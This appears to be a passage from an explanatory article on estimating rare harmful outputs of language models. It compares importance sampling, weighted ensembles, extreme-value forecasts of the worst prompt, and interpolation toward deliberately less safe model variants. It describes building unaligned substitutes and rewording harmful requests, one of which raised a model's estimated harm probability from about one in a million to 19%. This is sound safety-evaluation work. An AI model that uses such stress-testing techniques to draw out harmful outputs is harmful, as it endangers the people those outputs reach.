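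Substitute B fails just as often, but almost never in the second way. A typical sample of 100 responses contains only failures of the first kind and gives an estimate of 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true value. About one sample in 1,000 includes a failure of the second kind, and that one response raises the estimate to 8%, 800 times the true value. The estimator is still unbiased, but its variance is 6.4 times that of direct sampling.

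A typical sample from B contains no warning of this. All its harmful responses have the same weight, so their effective sample size looks perfect. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, explain the problem by splitting the squared relative standard error into two parts:

[(1 − *r*) + *χ*²] ÷ (*rn*)

Here *r* is the share of the substitute's responses that are harmful, and *χ*² measures how differently the two models divide their probability among the harmful responses. *χ*² is zero for A and about 32,000 for B. Making a substitute fail more often raises *r*, but it can also concentrate the failures on whichever kind is easiest to produce.

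Long responses make the weights less stable, because the weight of a response is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If each of 200 tokens is 5% more likely under the real model, the response has a weight of about 17,000.

A developer can keep every weight at or below 2 by drawing half the responses from the real model and using the mixture's probabilities in the weights. But with substitute B, the standard error would still be about 20% larger than with direct sampling, because the second way of failing is rare in both models.

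### How well importance sampling has worked

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested the method on five small open models and 313 plainly harmful requests. They first showed that one response per request isn't enough. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them when 10,000 responses per request were randomly sampled.

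They then built less safe substitutes and compared the importance-sampling estimates with those from direct sampling. Importance sampling needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many responses for similar accuracy, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses.

The reference values came from 10,000 direct responses per request. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a sample of that size contains one harmful response on average. The exact 95% interval for a count of one runs from 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000, so the comparison is a weak test of accuracy at rates of 1 in 10,000 or lower. The comparison also leaves out every request for which direct sampling found no harm. Some of the method's estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and nobody has checked those.

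Even an accurate estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to get around the safeguards. For one request to the model Phi-4, the most harmful rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful output from about 1 in a million to 19%.

Yang and colleagues could check much lower rates because they studied events, such as a particular token appearing in a short text, for which the model's next-token probabilities give precise reference values. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting the training of the substitute. On GPT-2, 95% of the estimates from 128 responses were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That is accurate enough to distinguish 1 in a million from 1 in a billion,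 but far too rough to detect a doubling. The training also relied on a signal tied directly to the token, and a developer may have no comparable signal for a harm that depends on the meaning of a whole response.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* uses 8 million generated texts to study completions with an estimated frequency of 1 in 100 trillion. Yang and colleagues object that no independent reference values exist for checking such rates. When they tried the method on events with known probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, it found no cases.

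### Spending more samples on promising beginnings

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the real model instead of a substitute. Their method starts many responses, pauses them at intervals, and groups the unfinished texts by how likely they seem to end in harm. It then copies texts in the small groups and drops some from the large ones, keeping each group's total weight the same.

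Suppose 1,000 responses are partly written, each with a weight of 0.001, and 10 of them look risky. The method might continue 500 copies of the risky texts, with a weight of 0.00002 each, and 500 of the others, with a weight of 0.00198 each. If 1% of the risky copies end in harm, those five harmful responses add 5 × 0.00002, or 10 in 100,000, to the estimate. Without copying, there would usually be no harmful responses. Grouping the responses poorly makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

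Liu and colleagues compared their method with that of Angell and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,024 responses per run and averaging five runs. The last column is the standard error that direct sampling would have with the same total number of responses:

| Type of request | Reference rate | Angell and colleagues | Weighted ensemble | Direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 31% too low | 14% too low | ±9% |
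| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 44% too low | 16% too low | ±7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% too high | 26% too high | ±28% |

The weighted ensemble was closer in all three cases. But direct sampling would probably have been closer still in the first two, because rates of several percent are high enough to estimate without special methods.

Another test used a small story-writing model that produced toxic text about once in 80,000 attempts. The best version of the weighted ensemble needed about half as many responses as direct sampling, while the method of Angell and colleagues gave more variable estimates than direct sampling would have. Liu and colleagues may not have tuned that method as well as its inventors would, but the result makes it risky to assume that a new task will need 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

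The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues widened their definition of toxic text after sampling, which made such text almost seven times as common. When they reused the old samples, the methods with a substitute gave estimates about 60% too low, because the substitutes rarely produced the newly included texts. The better of the weighted ensembles were off by no more than about 2%.

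### Forecasting the worst prompt

None of these methods can find a dangerous prompt that is missing from the sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how likely such prompts are to cause a failure. They estimate the failure probability *P* of each prompt in a small evaluation, then use extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, to forecast the highest *P* among many more prompts.

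They convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln *P*). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score is close to a straight line when the scores are high. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. In practice, this means that −log *P* for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In the following invented example the factor is 1.5, and the evaluation has 1,000 prompts, so only the first two rows are measurements:

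| One prompt in | has a failure probability of at least | −log₁₀ *P* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 2.7 |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 1.8 |
| 1 million | 6.5% | 1.2 |

If the line holds throughout the extrapolated range, the average failure probability over all prompts is about 1.3 in a million. About nine tenths of that comes from prompts rarer than 1 in 1,000, which the evaluation would mostly have missed, so the estimated harm rate depends mainly on the extrapolated part of the line.

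Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and their base versions, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50). They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, missed by a factor of 250 on average and was too low in 72% of cases.

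They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when every prompt gets one response:

1 − (1 − *P*₁)(1 − *P*₂) … (1 − *Pₙ*)

With 1,000 evaluation prompts, these forecasts were off by a factor of 20 on average. To save computing, most tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model can express the same information in many ways. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku instead used the share of sampled responses containing a telltale keyword, and its forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of 1.5 on average.

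In all these tests, the evaluation and deployment prompts came from the same source, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two differ. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that a forecast can fail even without such a shift. If an unusually dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the evaluation, the line describes only the ordinary prompts. If these carry little information about the dangerous kind, a better forecasting formula can't help.

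Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on real prompts that WildChat had marked as toxic, scoring each prompt by the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the worst of 2,050. They propose training models so that their risk scores follow a straighter line. This reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three, but a developer would have to change the model to make it easier to measure.

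### Interpolating between two versions of a model

Another method from 2026 extrapolates along a path between the real model and a less safe variant. At each step of a response, both models give every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The method mixes the two:

mixed score = *α* × (real model's score) + (1 − *α*) × (variant's score)

Setting *α* = 0 gives the variant, and *α* = 1 gives the real model. The developer measures the failure rate at several values of *α* where failures are common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to *α* = 1.

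Suppose the failure rate is 40% at *α* = 0.3, 10% at 0.4 and 2.5% at 0.5. The rate falls by a factor of four with each step, so extrapolating five more steps to the real model, at *α* = 1, gives about 2.4 in 100,000. But if the rate falls only by a factor of three per step after *α* = 0.5, the true rate is about 10 in 100,000, more than four times the estimate.

The test used harmful requests that the open model Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times in a row. The task was to identify which ones the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Interpolation did this as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses, and it also beat importance sampling. This reduction applies to sorting prompts into riskier and safer ones, which is easier than estimating their failure rates precisely.

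The method's developers caution that the straight line is an empirical finding and may not hold elsewhere. The method also has the same weakness as substitute B. If the variant fails only in the first way, the line leads to the real model's rate for that way, 2 in 100,000, and misses the other 8 in 100,000. Enough data would eventually correct this error with importance sampling, but with the straight-line method more data would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

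### From single prompts to a deployment rate

The harm rate in deployment is the average failure probability over all prompts. A developer can estimate it in two stages, first sampling prompts with probabilities based on a risk score, then estimating each sampled prompt's failure probability. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator still applies, with these estimates in place of labels of 0 or 1. If the estimates are unbiased, the estimated harm rate is too, even when each estimate is very noisy. This favours importance sampling and weighted ensembles over extrapolation, whose errors may all be in the same direction.

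Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 and the rest have none, for an overall rate of 1 in a million. Suppose also that 500 responses from a substitute give each risky prompt's probability with a relative standard error of 100%. The table shows the number of responses needed to estimate the overall rate with a standard error of 14%:

| Method | Prompts | Responses to judge |
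|---|---|---|
| One response per prompt | 50 million | 50 million |
| Importance sampling for each prompt | 10,000 | 5 million |
| The same, with a flag that covers 2% of traffic and all risky prompts | 200 | 100,000 |

Importance sampling cuts the total by a factor of 10, and the flag cuts it by another factor of 50, for a combined factor of 500. But a real flag will miss some risky prompts, so the developer also has to sample the unflagged 98% of traffic.

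Importance sampling helps only with harm that comes from rare outputs. If one prompt in a million fails every time and the others never do, the overall rate is still 1 in a million, but 500 responses to each prompt provide no more information than one. The developer would have to draw about 50 million prompts to find 50 of the dangerous ones, unless the risk score can identify them. An extreme-value forecast could estimate the rate from fewer prompts only if the dangerous prompts continued the trend of the ordinary ones.

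Applying interpolation to a whole sample of prompts at once can underestimate the failure rate, because prompts differ in how fast their failures disappear. The method is simpler, since the developer only has to replay the sample with several mixtures and extend the line for the average failure rate. But suppose the rate is 10% for all prompts at *α* = 0.5, and each step of 0.1 toward the real model cuts it tenfold for 99% of them and only by half for the other 1%. Extending the line from the first few measurements would give a rate of about 1 in a million for the real model, while the true average would be 32 in a million, almost all of it from the 1%.

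Importance sampling doesn't correct the judge's false positives, so people still have to review the flags, starting with those that have the largest weights.

Computing the weights requires the exact probabilities that both models assign to each response, so outside researchers can use importance sampling on open models but usually not on commercial ones. Angell and colleagues also tested only single responses from models that don't reason before answering. Written reasoning may add thousands of tokens, and each one makes the weights more variable. A replayed conversation supplies the earlier turns, but estimating harm over several new turns would require simulating the user. Because the prompts come from past traffic, the estimate doesn't cover attackers or new uses that change what people ask.

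A developer could test the whole procedure on a harm that is common enough to count, such as the self-harm responses that Williams and colleagues found in live traffic. If the two-stage estimate for the same model and traffic were a quarter of the counted rate, the substitute or the risk score would probably be missing most of the harm.
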